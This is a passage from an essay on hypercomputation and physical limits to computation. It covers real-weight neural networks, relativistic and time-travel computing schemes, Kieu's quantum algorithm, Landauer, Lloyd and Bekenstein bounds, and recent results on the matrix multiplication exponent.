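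If all the weights are rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers), these networks can do exactly what Turing machines can do. If the weights can be any real numbers, every language, including the uncomputable ones, has a network that recognizes it, although for most languages the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the string. Siegelmann and Sontag show that a network needs only one irrational weight to do more than a Turing machine can.

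For any language and any string length, there is a finite circuit of logic gates that correctly decides which strings of that length belong to the language. Siegelmann and Sontag encode all these circuits, one after another, in a single weight. The weight is an endless number in base 9 that uses only the digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, with an 8 separating each circuit from the next. When the network receives a string of length *n*, it reads digits from the weight until it reaches circuit *n*, then runs that circuit on the string. About 1,000 neurons are enough for every language, and only the weight changes from one language to another.

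The logician Martin Davis, who regarded hypercomputation as a myth, argued in *Precision and Turing-computability* (2002), an email discussion, that the networks compute ordinary computable functions of their weights. Because a real number can encode any set of whole numbers, he argued, the networks produce an uncomputable answer when someone has already put it in the weights. José Félix Costa (2002) replied that the inputs are finite strings, that the interesting result concerns what the networks can do in a reasonable time, and that he wasn't claiming anyone could build one. Davis answered that the weights are in effect inputs, so that "by allowing arbitrary inputs, she gets arbitrary outputs".

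Davis is right about where the power comes from, though the theorem about reasonable running times is not trivial, as Costa says. When running time may grow only polynomially with the length of the string, the networks can recognise exactly the languages that a Turing machine can recognise in polynomial time with a hint. The hint may depend on the string's length but not on the string itself, and the hint's length may also grow only polynomially. This result about an idealised network is precise and interesting, but it doesn't explain where a correct hint would come from.

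#### How many digits a machine could use

Siegelmann and Sontag give an example of a circuit with four gates, whose description takes 26 digits in base 9, or about 82 bits. In 2023, physicists measured the electron's magnetic moment to about 1.3 parts in 10^13, or about 43 bits, one of the most precise measurements of any physical constant. A weight known that precisely would give 13 correct base-9 digits, enough to describe two of the four gates. Ratios between the frequencies of the best atomic clocks are known to around 57 bits, which is still too few to describe this circuit, and the weight has to describe infinitely many circuits.

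Siegelmann and Sontag prove that the first *T* steps of a run depend on a number of bits of the weights that grows only in proportion to *T*, so no run of limited length needs infinitely many digits. Siegelmann (2003), in *Neural and Super-Turing Computing*, presents this as a sign that the networks are fairly robust, and suggests that a network might learn further digits of its weights as it runs, though it would still need a source of correct digits. The result also supports scepticism, because a network with suitable rational weights would behave identically in any run of limited length. Such a run therefore can't show that the network can do something Turing machines can't.

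Siegelmann's main defence is that a quantity can have physical effects without anyone knowing its exact value. The planets follow the exact strength of gravity whether or not anyone can measure it, and a real-valued weight could affect a network in the same way. This answers the point about measurement, but only if physical quantities have infinitely many digits. Broersma and colleagues object that a model can have features that the thing it describes lacks. Ecologists, for example, treat the size of an animal population as a real number, although it is always a whole number.

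#### What noise does to the digits

Even if the digits exist, the network has to keep them intact while it works. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen let random noise shift the neurons' values slightly at each step, and required only that the network be right with a fixed probability above one half. They proved that with any reasonable noise, however small, such networks can recognise only regular languages, even with unlimited time and real-valued weights. Regular languages are those that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. Such a machine can check whether a string has an even number of 1s, but not whether it has as many 1s as 0s, because the count it would need to keep can grow without limit.

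Common kinds of noise do even more damage. In *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, Maass and Sontag consider noise that follows a bell curve, so large disturbances are rare but always possible. A network with this noise can't reliably tell whether a long string began with a 0. Roughly speaking, the noise has some fixed chance *c* of erasing all trace of the past at every step. The chance that any memory of the first symbol survives *r* further steps is at most (1 − *c*)^*r*, which shrinks towards zero as *r* grows.

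Noise affects digital computers as well as analog ones, and Maass and Orponen say that their model covers both. A laptop also has a fixed memory, so strictly speaking it can recognise only regular languages. But we can give a laptop more memory when a task needs it. The network has a fixed number of neurons, so it can store more only by using finer and finer digits, which noise destroys first.

Siegelmann accepts that continuous noise can reduce the networks to this level, but points out that not all randomness does. A network with rational weights that consults a biased coin can still go beyond Turing machines if the probability of heads is a suitable real number. The infinity then enters through the coin's bias, because someone has to supply a coin with exactly the right one. Learning each further binary digit of that bias takes about four times as many tosses as the one before.

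### A quantity that outgrows every program

Ord's own suggestion avoids the need for precision. The shift function gives the largest number of steps taken by any Turing machine with *n* internal states that starts on a blank tape and eventually stops. Mathematicians proved in 2024 that the maximum for machines with two symbols and five states is 47,176,870 steps. With six states, it is larger than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below.

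No program can compute the shift function, or even a function that always stays above it. If one could, we could solve the halting problem by running each machine for the computed number of steps, since a machine still running after that would never stop. Suppose that a lamp somewhere in nature flashes at growing intervals, and that the wait in seconds before its *n*th flash is always longer than the shift function's value for *n*. To find out whether a six-state machine stops, we would start it at one step per second when the wait for the sixth flash began, and check whether it was still running when the flash came. We wouldn't need to measure the wait exactly, because any wait that is long enough will do.

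Ord finds this more promising than hoping to read the answers from nature digit by digit. But the quantity has to stay above the shift function, and no known process does so. Outgrowing every computable function isn't enough, because some functions do that and still can't be used to solve the halting problem. The uncomputable ingredient here would be the law that governs the lamp.

The wait is also a problem. *Finitistic Properties of High Complexity* (2017), which studies a Turing machine with a fast-growing sequence as its oracle, calls the physical assumption "surprisingly mild" and says the biggest difficulty is surviving long enough. "Mild" seems generous, but the paper seems right about the wait, since our universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old, a negligible fraction of the time before the sixth flash.

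We would also need a reason to trust the lamp. Ord admits that we could check it only in easy cases, and that real confidence would require a well-supported physical theory predicting that the waits are long enough.

### Whether the failures add up to a proof

Each of these objections applies to one design, and a defender can hope for a better one. *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* recommends staying agnostic about "a more ingenious design" even after rejecting a particular proposal, though it also tries to shift the burden of proof onto supporters. Nayebi similarly complains that critics usually say either that a design contains an infinity or that nobody has explained how to exploit the physics it relies on, and that neither objection rules out hypercomputers in general.

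Nayebi looks for a general argument in the work of the logician Robin Gandy, who in 1980 proposed four principles for machines that work in separate steps without randomness. Put loosely, a fixed rule takes the machine from each state to the next; it has a limited number of levels of parts within parts; its parts have a limited size and fit together in only one way; and each part of the new state depends only on a limited neighbourhood in the old one. The last principle reflects the assumptions that parts can't be arbitrarily small and that no signal travels faster than light. Gandy proved that a machine that obeys all four can compute only what a Turing machine can.

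The accelerating machine breaks the principle about neighbourhoods if its signals have no speed limit or its parts can shrink indefinitely. Jack Copeland and Oron Shagrir replied to Gandy that such examples show the principles are too narrow, because these are machines in a perfectly good sense and some physical theories permit them. Nayebi answers with the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's conditions for when people can use a process to compute. People must be able to read its inputs and outputs, choose which question it answers, repeat it, and say what the right answer is without referring to the process. They must also be able to build the machine, and it must work reliably.

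For most designs, the argument depends mainly on the condition that people must be able to build the machine. Nayebi decides whether they can by asking whether the design contains an infinity or leaves its physics vague. The general argument therefore relies on the same objections it was supposed to improve on, plus the assumption that everything we can build is finite. Nayebi states that assumption openly and grants that a new physical theory could overturn it.

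Gandy's principles don't cover analog machines, but Nayebi reports a separate argument Gandy made about them. Suppose a machine must say which of the first thousand programs stop. Gandy claimed that, using standard physics, nobody could design an analog machine to get all thousand answers right unless they already knew an upper limit on how long the programs that stop will run. But anyone who knew that limit could run the thousand programs on an ordinary computer for that long and wouldn't need the analog machine. Gandy meant this as a challenge to designers, and it is a good one, but it doesn't rule out something like Ord's lamp, where the limit would come from nature and the designer would know only the law behind it.

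Ord and Copeland reply to the critics that nobody has proved hypercomputers impossible and that the question is empirical. Ord says we should call faster-than-light travel or perfect measurement impossible "relative to our best theories", and notes that Newtonian physics allowed unlimited speeds and had no place for randomness. According to *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026), each physical theory has its own version of the physical Church–Turing thesis, and the thesis may be true for one theory and false for another.

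*Provability vs. Execution* (2025) correctly says that nobody has shown any proposed hypercomputer to be physically realisable, but it gives the Church–Turing thesis as the reason. The original thesis isn't about machines, and the physical version can't be the reason because it only asserts that no such machine exists.

Konstantine Arkoudas, whom Broersma and colleagues cite, objects that physics alone can't determine what is computable, because a physical process counts as a computation only when someone interprets its states as symbols. Somebody does have to choose an interpretation, but once we agree that a green light means "this program stops", the device's behavior determines whether the light comes on for the right programs. Copeland is right to call that an empirical matter.

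Ord and Copeland are right that mathematics doesn't rule out hypercomputers, but they haven't given a reason to expect one. Ord goes too far in saying that decades of failure to find a way of building one are "not good evidence" of impossibility. The failures are weak evidence, since few people have tried, but the failed designs that specify a mechanism all require endless precision, endless subdivision or an unknown law, none of which known physics provides. A new proposal would be much more interesting if its infinity came from a theory that physicists already accept, which is why the designs that use general relativity have attracted serious attention.

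## Checking whether spacetime or quantum effects could supply endless computation

In general relativity, the time that passes on a traveller's own watch, called proper time, depends on the route, so two clocks that part and meet again can disagree. Someone who wants the result of a long computation could therefore leave the computer on a route where much time passes and take a route where little does. The extra computing time gained this way is usually finite, but in some solutions of Einstein's equations it is infinite.

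### Malament–Hogarth spacetimes

In a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, a computer can follow a path of infinite proper time while light from every point on that path reaches a single event (one place at one moment). An observer can reach that event in finite proper time. The computer runs at its normal speed throughout, unlike the Zeno machine, whose steps keep getting shorter.

An observer who wants to know whether a program ever stops gives it to the computer and sets off for the event. The computer runs the program and sends a flash of light if it stops. A flash from any stage of the endless run would reach the observer by the time of the event, so if none has arrived by then, the program never stops.

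Mark Hogarth described computers of this kind in the early 1990s. *The Computational Status of Physics* (2008) explains that he later defined a hierarchy of them, in which computers in more elaborate spacetimes can decide harder problems and the most powerful can decide every statement of arithmetic.

A spacetime that allows endless computation is easy to define mathematically if we ignore how it could form. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* describes a toy example by John Earman and John Norton, who took flat spacetime, deleted one point and stretched times and distances without limit near the gap. A computer heading for the missing point then has infinite time. No known process deletes points from spacetime, so the examples worth checking are those that might describe real objects.

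### A computer in orbit round a black hole

The best candidate is a rotating black hole, which Etesi and Németi (2002), in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, worked out in detail. In the standard solution, called the Kerr solution, the hole has two horizons, at radii

*r* = *m* ± √(*m*² − *a*²),

where *m* stands for its mass and *a* for its rotation, both expressed as lengths. Nothing that crosses the outer horizon can come back out. The computer stays outside in a circular orbit. The observer falls in on a carefully chosen path and reaches the inner horizon after a finite time, by which point every signal that the computer ever sends has caught up. Both of them are in free fall, so neither has to survive any acceleration.

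A black hole that doesn't rotate (*a* = 0) would not work because it has no inner horizon, and the observer hits the singularity at the centre before the computer's later signals can arrive. In a rotating black hole, the singularity is a ring, which the observer can miss. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) remarks, with admitted exaggeration, that the Earth's entire population could jump in and live on inside, knowing whether the standard axioms of mathematics are consistent.

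Near the inner horizon, the observer may not be able to tell the computer's light from light from a singularity. Etesi and Németi guard against false alarms by using a code arranged in advance. The observer also notes when a signal arrives, calculates how many steps the computer had completed when it sent the signal, and reruns the program for that many steps. Checking for a false alarm therefore takes only a finite number of steps. The observer can't run this check if no signal arrives, which could also happen because the computer has broken down.

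A more dangerous problem is that the observer receives light from an endless future in a finite time, so the light's frequency and energy grow without limit. If the computer kept transmitting, the total energy would be infinite. Etesi and Németi answer that one short flash carries only finite energy. They also cite an estimate that tidal forces at the inner horizon of a black hole with ten million times the Sun's mass would stretch an object by less than one part in 10^55.

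Their answer covers the flash better than the computer. In a forum thread, *Can somebody explain this to me?*, one contributor points out that a working computer has mass and gives off heat, which the black hole would amplify along with the signal. A spacetime containing the computer therefore differs from the empty one in the calculation. Someone else notes that infinite time is useless without infinite memory. A computer with *n* bits of memory has only 2^*n* states, so after at most that many steps it must either stop or start repeating itself.

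Another participant replied that computability theory always ignores limits on memory. That is reasonable when asking what a Turing machine could do, but not when predicting a real hypercomputer, which would need physical memory. A computer that kept adding memory would keep gaining mass, which would change the black hole it orbits.

In a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, complete information about the universe at one moment doesn't determine everything that happens later. According to Roger Penrose's strong cosmic censorship conjecture, roughly stated, this never happens in realistic spacetimes. If the conjecture is true, the inner horizon of a real black hole differs from the one in the Kerr solution, and the scheme fails. But nobody has proved the conjecture in general, and physicists disagree about its exact form.

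Etesi and Németi claimed only that classical general relativity permits the device, and they named two quantum effects that might prevent it. The observer has to detect ever shorter flashes, and flashes shorter than the Planck time may have no physical meaning. Black holes also evaporate by giving off Hawking radiation, a faint glow that quantum theory predicts. One with the mass of the Sun would take around 10^67 years to evaporate, which would still limit the computer to a finite running time.

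Rotating black holes almost certainly exist. When Etesi and Németi wrote their paper, the heavy object at the centre of the Milky Way was only a candidate black hole. Since then, detectors have recorded gravitational waves from merging black holes, and in 2022 the Event Horizon Telescope released an image of the one at the centre of our galaxy. These observations are all of the outside of black holes. Nobody has observed an inner horizon, and an observer who reached one could not report back.

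### How much time an observer can gain

In their April 2026 paper *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, Leron Borsten and Hyungrok Kim calculated how quantum theory limits such schemes. They define the time advantage α as the computer's proper time divided by the observer's. If α is a million, the computer runs for a million seconds while the observer ages one second. A Malament–Hogarth spacetime would make α infinite.

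The simplest case is flat spacetime, where the effect is the twin paradox, in which the twin who accelerates ages less. So the observer should accelerate while the computer coasts. Seen from the computer, the observer speeds away, slows down, turns round and comes back.

Suppose the observer feels a constant acceleration *a* for a proper time τ. In natural units, which set the speed of light and the other constants needed here to 1, and in the frame where the observer starts at rest, the trip takes a time sinh(*a*τ)/*a* and covers a distance (cosh(*a*τ) − 1)/*a*. The computer coasts between the same two events. Proper time on a coasting path is √(time² − distance²), which here simplifies to (2/*a*) sinh(*a*τ/2). Dividing by τ gives

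α = sinh(*a*τ/2) / (*a*τ/2).

Since sinh(*y*)/*y* is never more than e^*y*, the natural logarithm of α is at most *a*τ/2. This sets no limit by itself, because relativity allows any acceleration. The limit comes from the Unruh effect, a prediction of quantum field theory that an accelerating observer finds empty space warm, with a temperature *T* = *a*/2π. An observer who can't survive temperatures above *T* can't accelerate at more than 2π*T*, so

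ln α ≤ π*T*τ.

In ordinary units, the right-hand side is π*k*\_B*T*τ/ħ, where *k*\_B is Boltzmann's constant and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For an observer who can survive 300 K, roughly room temperature, the limit is about 1.2 × 10^14 e-folds per second, where each e-fold multiplies α by e, or about 2.72. This requires an acceleration of about 7 × 10^22 metres per second squared, more than 10^21 times the acceleration due to gravity on Earth. It would crush any known material, even if the observer could survive the heat.

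The limit is therefore very loose. At that acceleration, half a trillionth of a second for the observer would give the computer about 80,000 years. The limit leaves out the energy needed to launch the observer fast enough, which for a one-kilogram observer would be all the energy contained in the matter of about 50 Earths. A person who felt an acceleration equal to Earth's gravity for ten years would gain only about 169 years of computer time.

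The bound thus excludes an infinite speed-up but allows enormous finite ones, and no finite speed-up makes a hypercomputer.

Borsten and Kim also look for ways to avoid the limit. An observer who circles the computer gains less in the long run than one who accelerates in a straight line. If space closed up on itself like the surface of a cylinder, the observer could circle it without accelerating and would feel no Unruh heat. But space of that shape has a vacuum energy, known as the Casimir effect, which becomes more intense as the observer moves faster and eventually destroys the observer.

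In de Sitter space, the kind of expanding universe ours seems to be becoming, the advantage levels off instead of growing exponentially. At the measured strength of dark energy, an observer who can survive 300 K gains at most a factor of roughly 10^32.

#### Anti-de Sitter space

Anti-de Sitter space is a solution of Einstein's equations in which empty space has negative energy. It is also a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, in which the observer stays put while the computer accelerates steadily outwards. The computer travels forever by its own clock, but by the observer's clock it reaches the edge of space and all its signals return in a finite time.

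The observer feels no heat in this scheme, but the computer is exposed to a constant temperature *T*. Even if the computer can withstand this temperature, thermal radiation contains a few particles of very high energy. They are exponentially rare, but over an infinite time one is certain to destroy the computer. If the computer can survive collisions up to energy *E*, the logarithm of its lifetime is about *E*/*T*. Borsten and Kim estimate that ln α is then at most about 4*E*τ, which has the same form as the flat-space limit.

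Our universe doesn't seem to be of this type. Astronomers have found that its expansion is accelerating, which suggests that empty space has positive energy.

#### Black holes again

Borsten and Kim first consider whether the rotating black hole would evaporate, because the computer has infinite time only if the hole lasts forever. Electric charge, or some other conserved quantity, might stop a hole from evaporating completely. They cite the swampland conjectures, proposed rules for which theories are compatible with quantum gravity, as evidence against this. Surrounding the hole with radiation as hot as its own could also preserve it, but the computer would then be exposed to that radiation, and a high-energy particle would eventually destroy it, as in anti-de Sitter space.

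This makes the advantage finite, but it can still exceed the flat-space limit. The observer can make the trip between the horizons take as little proper time as they like by falling faster, so one fall can easily exceed the limit. The limit applies only to the long-run average, but the observer could raise that average above the limit by surviving the fall and repeating it in one black hole after another.

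To rule this out, Borsten and Kim rely on a principle proposed by Netta Engelhardt and Gary Horowitz, which implies that the inner horizon burns up anything that tries to cross it. They also cite numerical and mathematical work in which small disturbances leave the geometry there no longer smooth. Etesi and Németi, relying on earlier calculations, had described an inner horizon that was much safer to cross. The principle matters even more for a black hole with the greatest possible spin or charge, because such a hole has a temperature of zero and need not destroy the computer, so only the ban on crossing stops the scheme.

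#### What the limit leaves open

The paper examines the known schemes one at a time, so its arguments may not cover a new one. The black-hole argument is less secure than the flat-spacetime limit because it depends on unproved conjectures about quantum gravity. The flat-spacetime limit needs only relativity and quantum field theory, so someone who rejects those conjectures can still accept it.

Borsten and Kim also assume that the observer has a body and explicitly exclude observers made purely of information. If a machine could record a mind as data and send it to a distant mirror as a beam of light, no time would pass for that mind until the beam returned. The computer could run for an arbitrarily long time in between, but that time would still be finite, so this would not decide the halting problem.

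### Sending the answer back in time

A closed timelike curve is a path through spacetime that leads a traveller into their own past. In *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves*, Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini (2016) explain that the paradoxes of time travel are ignored by the seemingly easy plan for endless computation, in which a computer works for as long as necessary and sends the answer back to the start. For example, if a computer receives a 0 from the future, changes it to a 1 and sends that back, it should have received a 1. The same contradiction arises if it receives a 1 and sends back a 0.

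They adopt a solution that the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1991, in which the probabilities are the same after a trip round the loop as before it. In the example, 0 and 1 each have a probability of one half, so swapping them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Any system with a finite number of possible states has at least one such set of probabilities.

To decide whether a program stops, the loop carries a text that is supposed to record the program's first steps. On each trip, a computer checks the record and follows three rules:

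- If the record shows the program stopping, leave it alone.
- If the record is correct but the program is still running, toss a coin, then either add the next step or go back to an empty record.
- If the record contains a mistake, go back to an empty record.

If the program stops, the only stable outcome is the complete record of its run, because unfinished records keep turning into the complete one, which never changes back. If the program runs forever, the stable outcome is a probability distribution over unfinished records: the empty record has probability 1/2, a record of one step has probability 1/4, a record of two steps has probability 1/8, and so on. Reading the record once is therefore enough to tell whether the program stops, because the record is complete if it does and unfinished if it doesn't.

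The loop must have infinite capacity, because it has to be able to carry a record of any length. When the program runs forever, the record contains only one step on average, but when the program stops, no computable formula limits the record's length. With any fixed limit on its memory, the loop could greatly speed up some calculations but would compute nothing that a Turing machine can't. Aaronson and colleagues prove that even without a limit, computers with such a loop can solve only the problems that an ordinary computer with a halting oracle can solve.

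The loop could also be consistent if the computer's circuit boards melted, because the ruined computer could then go round unchanged, and no one would learn whether the program stops. Engineers normally ignore such failures because they can make them very unlikely, but the failures may not stay unlikely when the only alternative is an answer to the halting problem. Deutsch himself expected this kind of breakdown, whereas Aaronson and colleagues treat it as an open question about the laws of physics.

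General relativity has solutions that contain closed timelike curves, but nobody has observed one, and making one where none existed seems to require exotic conditions such as negative energy. Settling whether one can be made probably requires a theory of quantum gravity. Deutsch's rule is a further assumption that doesn't follow from general relativity or quantum field theory. Under a rival rule from Seth Lloyd and colleagues, these curves compute nothing new unless the user can also discard every run that never finishes.

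Aaronson and colleagues don't object if readers take the result as evidence that such loops can't exist. But that inference assumes that nature can't solve the halting problem, so it can't also be evidence for the physical Church–Turing thesis.

### Kieu's quantum algorithm

The physicist Tien Kieu proposed a hypercomputer that needs no unusual spacetime. In *Quantum adiabatic algorithm for Hilbert's tenth problem* (2003), he claimed that a quantum procedure could determine in finite time whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich had completed the proof that no Turing machine can do this for every equation. A method that worked for every equation would also solve the halting problem.

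Kieu's procedure starts with a simple quantum system in its lowest-energy state. The experimenter then slowly changes the forces on the system until its possible energies are the squares of the polynomial's values. The lowest possible energy is now zero if the equation has a solution and at least 1 if it doesn't. By the adiabatic theorem of quantum mechanics, the system stays in its lowest-energy state under suitable conditions if the change is slow enough. Measuring the final energy would then show whether the equation has a solution, as though the system had tried infinitely many numbers at once.

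The difficulty is knowing how slowly the process must run. *The quantum algorithm of Kieu does not solve the Hilbert's tenth problem* (Tsirelson, 2001) shows that no running time fixed in advance is sufficient in general. Its example is a function whose lowest value occurs at one very large number. The starting state has almost no overlap with that number, so the system hardly responds to it in the time allowed, and the measurement misses the minimum.

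Kieu planned to keep repeating the experiment with longer running times. He would stop once one state turned up more than half the time, taking it to be the lowest state however short the run was. Smith's *Three counterexamples refuting Kieu's plan for "quantum adiabatic hypercomputation"* (2005) describes a four-state system that ends in the wrong state more than 99.999% of the time. Kieu objected that his own systems had a special structure. Smith then took one of them, kept only its first five states, and found that it ended in a wrong state with a probability above 99.9%, which Kieu's calculation confirmed.

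Kieu replied in *On the identification of the ground state based on occupation probabilities* that a suitable choice of one parameter always removes the problem in the five-state example. But the algorithm needs a criterion that works for every equation, and fixing one example doesn't provide that.

Without the criterion, the procedure can confirm a solution but can't establish that none exists, which is also true of an ordinary computer that tries one number after another. If the measured energy is zero, the experimenter can read off the numbers and check them in the equation. If it is above zero, either the equation has no solution or the change was too fast. *Quantum Hypercomputation* (Hagar and Korolev, 2007) explains that a long enough running time exists for each equation, but no program can calculate it in general.

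The apparatus would also have to be perfect. Hodges, in *Can quantum computing solve classically unsolvable problems?* (2005), gives the example 2*M*² = *N*², which has no solution in positive whole numbers because the square root of 2 is irrational. The experimenter has to build the 2 into the forces on the system. If the value is instead 1.99996164, an error of about two parts in 100,000, then *M* = 10,000 and *N* = 14,142 is a solution, and the machine is testing the wrong equation. A more accurate setting only moves the false solutions to larger numbers, which the search also has to cover.

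Ordinary quantum mechanics permits Kieu's system only as an idealisation, with infinitely many usable states and exact forces. Engineers have built quantum machines that work by similar slow changes, but these have finitely many qubits. Nobody has observed one computing something that a Turing machine can't.

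## Working out what known physics allows and how far it might be revised

A computer that performs only finitely many steps could be far more powerful than any that exists today, and physicists can estimate the limits of its power. A claim about future minds that stays within those limits could come true through very good engineering alone, but one that goes beyond them can be true only if known physics is wrong or incomplete.

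### Limits on heat, speed and memory

Erasing information produces heat. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer at temperature *T* must give off at least

*E* = *k*\_B*T* ln 2

for each bit it erases, where *k*\_B is Boltzmann's constant. The laws of motion never turn two different states into the same one, so when a computer resets a bit to 0, the information about its old value has to go somewhere else, such as the random motion of nearby molecules. At room temperature, the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, put the figure for a modern transistor at about 10^−16 joules per operation, roughly 35,000 times as much.

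Computers can avoid most of this erasure. In 1973, Charles Bennett showed that a machine can carry out any computation in reversible steps, which erase nothing. But real machines make mistakes, and correcting a mistake means erasing the record of it. If one step in a million flips a bit wrongly, the computer has to erase about 2 × 10^−5 bits per step. This is very little, but Reilly and Lloyd point out that the total number of bits erased still grows in proportion to the length of the computation.

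Quantum mechanics limits speed. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a system with average energy *E*, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least a time πħ/2*E* to reach a state that a measurement could tell apart from the original with certainty. *Spacetime foam* (2008) gives the short proof. Let *p*\_n be the probability that the system has energy *E*\_n. At time *t*, the new state is perfectly distinguishable from the old one only if the averages of cos(*E*\_n*t*/ħ) and sin(*E*\_n*t*/ħ), weighted by these probabilities, are both zero. For every *x* ≥ 0,

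cos *x* ≥ 1 − (2/π)(*x* + sin *x*).

Putting *x* = *E*\_n*t*/ħ and averaging both sides gives 0 ≥ 1 − 2*Et*/πħ, so *t* is at least πħ/2*E*.

The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied this to a computer with a mass of one kilogram. If each logical operation requires one such change, the computer can perform at most 2*E*/πħ operations per second, which is 5.4 × 10^50 if it uses all the energy in its matter, *E* = *mc*². Today's fastest supercomputers perform around 10^18 arithmetic operations per second. Adding processors doesn't raise the limit, because each one gets less energy and runs more slowly. Lloyd says ordinary laptops are so far below the limit because nearly all their energy is in the mass of their particles, where it does no computing, and because they use billions of electrons to store a single bit.

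Lloyd's figure is less certain than the theorem behind it. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes quantum systems whose steps can become arbitrarily fast for a given energy as the computation gets longer. He concludes that a speed limit needs further assumptions, such as how densely a computer can store information and how fast it can send it. But *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* estimates that gravity lowers the limit about a thousandfold for parallel computers and a billionfold for computers that take one step at a time.

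The figure also doesn't show that anyone could build such a machine. Lloyd's most extreme design compresses the kilogram into a black hole, and Reilly and Lloyd now doubt that anyone could program it. The number of operations a black hole performs before it evaporates grows with the fourth power of its mass, but its memory grows only with the square. By Reilly and Lloyd's formula, a one-kilogram black hole would run out of room for the by-products of error correction unless it made fewer than about five errors in 10^16 operations.

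The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, limits memory. A sphere of radius *R* that contains energy *E* can hold at most

*I* = 2π*ER*/(ħ*c* ln 2) bits.

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, expresses the Bekenstein bound as about 2.6 × 10^43 bits per kilogram per metre of radius. By this limit, a proton could hold at most 44 bits, and a kilogram in a one-litre sphere at most 1.6 × 10^42. Practical limits are much lower. Sandberg cites a calculation that a kilogram of light in a one-litre box could hold about 2 × 10^31 bits, and an estimate for a molecular memory that works out at 5 × 10^24 bits per litre.

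Even a very loose limit on memory is a problem for some hypercomputers. Siegelmann and Sontag's neural network needs a weight with infinitely many correct digits. If the Bekenstein bound is right, no object of finite size and energy could hold them. Bekenstein based his argument on black holes, and physicists have since proved versions of the bound within quantum field theory.

### What the whole universe could compute

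Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, made a similar estimate for everything we can observe. Light has had time to reach us from a region of volume roughly *c*³*t*³, where *t* is the age of the universe. If the average density of matter is ρ, that region contains energy ρ*c*² × *c*³*t*³. Dividing by ħ gives the operations per second, and multiplying by *t* gives the total since the Big Bang:

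number of operations ≈ ρ*c*⁵*t*⁴/ħ ≈ 10^120.

Lloyd estimates that the matter in the observable universe could hold about 10^90 bits. He ignores factors such as 2π, so the estimate could easily be off by a factor of ten or more. He also calculated, erring on the high side, that all the computers built by about 2001 had performed no more than about 2 × 10^31 operations.

The expansion of the universe is speeding up, which puts distant matter permanently out of reach. *Universal Limits on Computation* finds that an observer in such a universe can therefore do only a finite amount of computing in the future, comparable to Lloyd's figure for the past.

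Suppose a computer tries to solve a problem with 400 yes-or-no choices by checking every combination. There are 2^400 combinations, or about 2.6 × 10^120. At one operation per combination, the search would use up all the operations that, by Lloyd's estimate, the observable universe could have performed so far. Errors in the estimate hardly matter, because a thousand times more capacity would allow only ten more choices.

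A star's energy would run out much sooner. If a room-temperature computer used the Sun's whole output for five billion years and erased one bit for each combination, Landauer's limit would allow it to finish a search with 213 yes-or-no choices but not one with 214. Many encryption systems use 256-bit keys, so this computer couldn't try every possible key.

These numbers apply only to trying every combination. Airlines routinely solve scheduling problems with thousands of yes-or-no choices, using programs that rule out huge numbers of combinations at once. A very intelligent mind might likewise find a weakness in an encryption system and not need to search for the key. Quantum computers can search with far fewer steps, roughly the square root of the number of combinations, so 800 choices would take them about as many steps as 400 take an ordinary computer. Mathematicians have proved that no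 quantum method can do substantially better on problems with no structure to exploit.

### Theorems, laws and records

People use the word "limit" for things that deserve very different amounts of confidence.

| Basis of the limit | Example | How someone might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | No program decides the halting problem | Use a method that the theorem doesn't cover |
| Well-tested law | No signal travels faster than light | Find new physics outside the tested range |
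| Engineering record | The fastest computer chip so far | Build a better one |

Matrix multiplication shows the difference between the best result so far and a proven limit. The obvious method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices, or grids of numbers, takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found one that needs only about *n*^2.81 operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication, the smallest power that any method can get arbitrarily close to, can't be less than 2, because the answer has *n*² entries to fill in. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) describes 2 as mathematicians' goal, and by 2024 they had reached about 2.371.

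In autumn 2026, OpenAI's AI-generated proofs lowered the exponent for matrix multiplication to 9/4. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, soon gave an independent proof that constructs the method explicitly. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that this proof works by contradiction. A faster method would make it possible to repeatedly compress networks that check a list for duplicates, until they were smaller than another theorem allows. OpenAI wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the proof passed two separate checking programs after being rebuilt outside OpenAI.

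Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, but it would have been wrong to assume that a superintelligence would reach it. It would also have been a mistake to conclude from decades of slow progress that 2.371 was the limit, because it was only the best known result and nobody had proved that it couldn't be improved.

For matrices with a million rows, *n*² is 10^12 and *n*^(9/4) is about 3 × 10^13. OpenAI's paper also gives a minimum for each size, here about 1.6 × 10^13 multiplications or divisions. No mind can use fewer with a method that does exact arithmetic on the entries and works for every pair of matrices. The theorem doesn't rule out shortcuts for special matrices, such as those that are mostly zeros.

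Physical limits usually combine a theorem with a physical law. The Margolus–Levitin result is a theorem about quantum mechanics, so it applies to real computers only if quantum mechanics is true of them. People can also derive a wrong limit from a sound law. Around 1950, the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that every logical operation must give off a minimum amount of heat. Landauer's work showed that only operations that lose information must give off this heat, so Bennett's reversible computer can go below von Neumann's limit without violating thermodynamics.

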